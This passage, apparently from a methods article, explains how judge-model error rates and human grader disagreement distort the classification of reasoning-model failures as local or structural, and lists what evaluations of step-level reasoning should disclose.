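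A judge's mistakes can distort the split between local and structural failures in either direction. Suppose that 100 wrong answers each contain exactly one invalid step. A judge that misses 20% of invalid steps will find nothing wrong in 20 of the traces, and the evaluation will wrongly report those 20 as structural failures. Now suppose that all 100 are structural failures with 20 valid steps each. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of valid steps will flag at least one step in about 33 of the traces, and the evaluation will wrongly report those as local failures. Tools that check claims against evidence also miss most structural failures.

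Judges are usually measured against human graders, but humans disagree too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) says that grading proofs written in ordinary language is often subjective, which makes human labels hard to avoid. Jacovi and colleagues had five people label each step of 1,226 chains of thought. Agreement on logical steps was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 18% of the chains, at least one step had no label that three of the five agreed on. Of the disputed logical steps, 42% involved calculations and units, and 29% came after an invalid inference.

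### What an evaluation should disclose

To check a claim that a model's failures are mostly local or mostly global, a reader needs to know:

- Whether the graders saw the full reasoning, a summary or a written solution, and how they divided it into steps.
- Whether they judged each step against the earlier steps or the original premises alone, and what they did with steps after an error.
- How many wrong answers had only invalid steps, only a structural fault, or both. Counts are better than percentages, because readers can regroup them.
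- How long the traces were, and whether error-free traces entered the average first-error position.
- How many wrong steps the judge missed and how many valid ones it flagged. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also reports how often a judge finds every error in a proof, which matters for telling a single slip from a spread failure.
- Whether the judge's test matches its use. As *GPRM* (2026) explains, ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error, while PRMBench also asks for all the others. Success on ProcessBench is therefore little evidence that a judge can count errors.
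- Whether the judge is related to a model under test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using one family of judges for both training and evaluation is circular, and recommends an unrelated judge or a sample labelled by people. PhysElite raises a similar concern, since Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the three judges and also received the highest step score.
- How often human graders agreed before they settled their differences.
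- How many times the model attempted each problem, and how often it failed in the same way.

The evaluators should also publish a random sample of traces with every step's label, so that other people can regrade them. If the evaluators say that a particular kind of error causes the wrong answers, they should report what happened when they removed errors of that kind.
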